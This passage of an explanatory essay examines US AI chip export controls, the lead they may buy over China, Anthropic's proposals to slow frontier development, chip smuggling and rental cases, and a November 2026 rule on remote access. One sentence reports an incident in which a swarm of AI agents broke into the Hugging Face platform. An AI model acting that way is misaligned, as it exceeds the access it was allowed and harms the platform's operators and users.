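At Amodei's rate or Epoch AI's, the resulting lead falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. At MIRI's rate, a country that spent six months on safety would have one to four months left. High rates like MIRI's probably fit a follower that can distill better, since a distilled model looks very efficient if one counts only its own training. The controls therefore probably do gain time, but much less if Washington cannot stop distillation.

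Falling compute needs also weaken another safety argument for controlling chips. Some plans for an international slowdown depend on monitoring every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, because chips are easier to count than ideas and large clusters are hard to hide. backslashN worries that if a frontier model needs only 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train one.

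### Whether a lead would go to caution

Amodei has become more insistent about slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

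If the US slowed down by a year or two while China did not, it would use up most or all of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to gain. The loss might be smaller because Chinese labs that depend on copying American models would have less to copy. The six-month slowdown discussed in the ChinaTalk interview would fit within a two-year lead much more easily than Amodei's newer proposal, so his plan includes coordination with China as well as export controls.

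Companies have taken more modest steps so far. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself and has delayed one large training run by six weeks.

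In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated what these steps would achieve. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
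| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay had an effect of only two or three days. By these estimates, the US's current lead is long enough to allow for Anthropic's own measures, and perhaps for the proposed law too. A longer lead would matter for safety only if someone were willing to slow down much more.

Competition among American companies is a further obstacle. Export controls can put these companies ahead of DeepSeek, but they don't give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI or Google. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this problem is easier to solve because one law can bind all American companies. He is right, but this means the time gained from the controls helps safety only if Congress or the companies choose to use it that way. By September he was warning that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and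 would need government support.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic would use the time well. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Its signers hold differing views on AI, and include Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Anyone who accepts the statement has less reason to believe that an American lead would make AI safer, though the statement does not argue against chip controls.

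Anthropic also has a large financial stake. It raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei is calling for a slower race while running the company that is winning it. In his September essay, Amodei promises that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which would benefit whichever company is ahead. Nvidia has a financial interest on both sides of the dispute because it pledged in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

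### Rivalry and cooperation with China

A slowdown of several years would almost certainly need China's agreement, and the controls may make that harder to get. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the US obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that keeping chips from China could give democracies a "commanding and long-lasting lead," although he added that China should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine. A Chinese official who reads this has little reason to treat an American call for caution as neutral advice.

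Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that talks with China on safety are most promising when the US is far ahead, because the US then has more influence. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was skeptical about such talks but would try them. He understood that the Chinese side had shown little interest in earlier American approaches, and guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer. He thought that only compelling evidence that AI threatened every country would persuade two rival powers to hold back.

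The evidence so far does not show whether controls block cooperation. In September 2026, almost four years after the first controls, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But it had allowed H200 sales to China that January, and a government can report an accident much more easily than it can slow down its companies.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the US has over China. He thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. But if Beijing refused a deal and raced ahead, he thinks the US should develop AI as slowly as it can without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

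## Smuggling, rented chips and access for other countries

In April 2025, about two weeks before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic asked the government to tighten part of it. The rule let each buyer in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered to make smuggling harder. It also wanted countries with secure data centers to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington. As examples of smuggling, it cited a fake pregnant belly stuffed with chips and a shipment packed alongside live lobsters.

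Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. Customs officers had reported both cases, but the fake belly held ordinary processors and the lobsters were shipped with graphics cards. A server with eight H100s weighs well over 100 kilograms, so Nvidia was right that people don't smuggle one across a border under their clothes. Large-scale smuggling looks more like ordinary trade. A company in a country that may buy the chips orders them for a data center there, then ships them on to China.

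Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries over the internet. Whether the chips are smuggled or rented, the first buyer is in a third country, and BIS cannot tell from an order whether a Malaysian cloud company is legitimate or a front. Stricter checks stop more fronts, but they also delay orders from hospitals, universities and companies that have nothing to do with China.

### How many chips reach China

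Huang no longer denies the smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this in public before. His admission does not establish how many chips are smuggled.

Guilty pleas give a minimum estimate of the scale of smuggling. In October 2025, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the case on December 8, the same day that Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200.

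In a much larger case, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The servers sold in the alleged scheme were worth about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say the defendants used non-working replicas to fool inspectors. If that is true, counting servers during an inspection is a poor safeguard against diversion.

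There are only estimates of the total number of chips smuggled. CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because CNAS worked from scattered reports of deals and sellers and had to allow for unreported trade. Smuggling would hardly matter to Chinese AI at the low end of the range, but at the high end it would undo much of what the controls achieve.

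Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, give a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (2026). They say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips.

Part of their evidence is public trade data. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records imports by the country where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country they were shipped to. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license.

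Prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about what a server with eight top Nvidia chips costs. SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If all of it consisted of eight-chip servers at $400,000 each:

11,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

At 2 kilowatts each, these chips would draw about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and the firm's private sources. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-export from the United States. Customs data also cannot distinguish smuggled servers from the H200s that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China that year. The public data are therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they do not confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

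### Renting instead of smuggling

In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that sales to companies with a Chinese parent needed a license wherever the chips went. A Chinese company therefore could not buy chips through a Malaysian subsidiary without a license, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean company that had bought them.

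Chinese developers openly rented chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. A year later Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly used American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He listed remote access alongside smuggling, but the two differ in law because much of this renting needed no license at the time. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has now made statements, which the firm calls "contestable", about whether past arrangements were legal.

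A Chinese lab can train a model nearly as well on rented chips as on its own. Rented chips are a less secure long-term supply, because the US can cut off access, as BIS has now tried to do. The rental market also complicates Nvidia's claim that controls push Chinese developers toward Huawei, because many Chinese companies could keep using CUDA as long as they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

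### Megaspeed and Nvidia's own checks

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Congress became much more interested in the case in November 2026, after reports that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

Huang told senators that he had learned of the investigation in 2024. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. A day earlier, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told House investigators that he ordered the block in October 2025, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. The two men may have meant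 different steps, but investigators will want to know whether Megaspeed could still buy chips between June and October.

Brian Mast, who chairs that committee, said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, but Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*).

Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He also said that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about sales blocks it imposed in November on companies linked to the former executive. Those server makers distribute Nvidia's products in Southeast Asia, so the blocks may have little effect if the server makers don't know about them.

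Teter also described how BIS settled the security conditions for H200 sales to China. He received a draft from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and shared it with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. He then collected their edits and presented their position on a call with US officials, at Kessler's request. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these were the buyers whose conduct the conditions would restrict. Investigators asked Teter about reports that two firms the buyers wanted as intermediaries might be smuggling fronts. He questioned whether diversion within China mattered, though it matters a good deal if the aim is to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

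On November 30, the day before Huang's first interview, Nvidia announced stricter checks. It will require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia also promised to apply the government's new remote access rules worldwide and said it would hire a chief compliance officer who reports to both Huang and the board.

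The tool should make it harder to move chips into China unnoticed. It covers just over 100,000 data center chips so far, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not southern Malaysia from Singapore. Location checks don't prevent renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

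Huang has accepted stricter enforcement of export controls but still argues for looser rules. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) called the measures a pivot for him. Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to set limits on which chips go to "countries of concern" and how many, but the next day Huang defended selling Blackwell chips to China.

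### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own response on November 19, 2026. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the term that agencies must use for AI under a recent executive order.) The rule's full text is in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

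The first main change applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP for one data center or a group of linked ones:

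12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

That is small next to the 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned, but a developer with 758 chips of that speed could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centers. It could use the chips to serve customers or run separate experiments, but it would struggle to train one large model across the data centers.

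The license requirement also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, but this exemption could be hard to enforce because the same chips can be switched to training language models.

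The second change requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS can add more countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

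Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and the Malaysian branch of an American one each order 800 B200 chips, in 100 servers of eight, for buildings on the same street. Each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so 333 of them together stay just under the remote access threshold.

| What the company wants to do | Malaysian company | US company |
|---|---|---|
| Import the 800 chips | License needed | No license, but the exporter must report the sale |
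| Rent them to Malaysian hospitals and banks | No further license | No license |
| Rent up to 333 of them to Chinese companies | No further license | No license |
| Rent more than 333 of them to Chinese companies | Another license needed | License needed |

The Malaysian company has to wait for BIS even if all its customers are local hospitals. If the two companies compete for a hospital's business, only the American one can promise a delivery date. BIS has a reason to treat them differently, since it can fine or prosecute an American parent much more easily than a foreign one. But the servers in the Supermicro case came from an American manufacturer, so being based in the United States does not rule out diversion.

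For these five countries, BIS has gone further than Anthropic asked in 2025. Anthropic wanted to shrink the license-free allowance, but the new rule requires a license by default for everyone except US-owned companies. The same rule made access easier for much of the rest of the world by repealing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement.

The rule may need new legislation to support it. US export law was written for goods and technology that cross a border, and renting out a chip does not clearly move either across one. BIS therefore regulates the chip's sale and how its owner uses it. The Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, and Nvidia now supports such a law. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Another pending bill, the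 MATCH Act, mainly concerns chipmaking equipment. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

### What the rule has cost so far

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also said the government would notify 117 approved projects of the requirements. Johari asked Washington to explain how the licenses would work and what services data centers could still offer third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

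Even before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported. If such a law persuaded BIS to grant honest Malaysian companies their licenses quickly, it might help them more than a protest would.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies on December 1 but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia can admit any investor, but BIS decides whether that investor's facilities there can receive American chips. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reported that five days later Anwar called the situation quite worrying but under control and asked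 ministers to assess the impact. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported that in late November Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The halt may be temporary, as TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) says that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

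Financing became scarce even earlier. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes bankers who said that about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled by November 13, before BIS released the rule. The bankers were reacting to the smuggling investigations and to the controls they expected. Smuggling itself therefore harms the countries it passes through, because lenders and regulators start to suspect everyone there.

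The changes also affect smaller companies. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a hub in Malaysia, has customers who already passed background checks but now face what its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, called "an entirely new layer of compliance." Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes his worry about "vilifying an entire region." But Rudometkin also supported safeguards against bad actors and said the effect on business was still "to be determined."

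This is the best evidence so far for Nvidia's claim that controls slow the spread of AI, since the Diffusion Rule's caps never applied to anyone. But the evidence is only a few weeks old and consists of delays. Nobody yet knows how many projects will fail, how quickly BIS will grant licenses, or how much of the lost capacity Chinese tenants would have used. If they would have used most of it, the rule is doing what BIS intended and Malaysian users lose little computing power, although Malaysian landlords lose income. Huawei currently makes too few chips to fill the gap easily, and American cloud companies are likelier to benefit for now.

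### Renting from American companies

Anthropic argues that everyone should benefit from AI and that the United States should export American AI to trusted partners. Nvidia also wants the world to run on American technology. But Nvidia earns money when a Malaysian company buys its chips, while Anthropic earns money when that company pays to use Claude, so each has a commercial reason to prefer the kind of access it sells.

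Renting is enough for most users. A hospital that wants help reading scans needs a working model at a fair price and gains nothing from owning servers it has to power, cool and repair. A university can rent chips for a month to train a model in Malay. Small countries may not have enough demand to keep a large cluster busy.

Renting chips is a worse substitute for owning them when the customer is a government or a local cloud company. Much of the profit and some of the technical skill go abroad, and US law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in other countries. The provider can also cut a customer off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder, after new European Union sanctions. Nayara lost access to its email and went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

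A country that owns American chips still depends on Nvidia for software updates and replacements, and under the November rule it needs a license to turn the chips over to large Chinese customers. But if relations with Washington break down, chips that are already installed keep running, while a cloud provider can close an account overnight. That matters most for services such as tax collection and emergency calls. A country could own enough chips for those services and rent the rest, but in Malaysia a locally owned data center for even that small share now needs a license from BIS.
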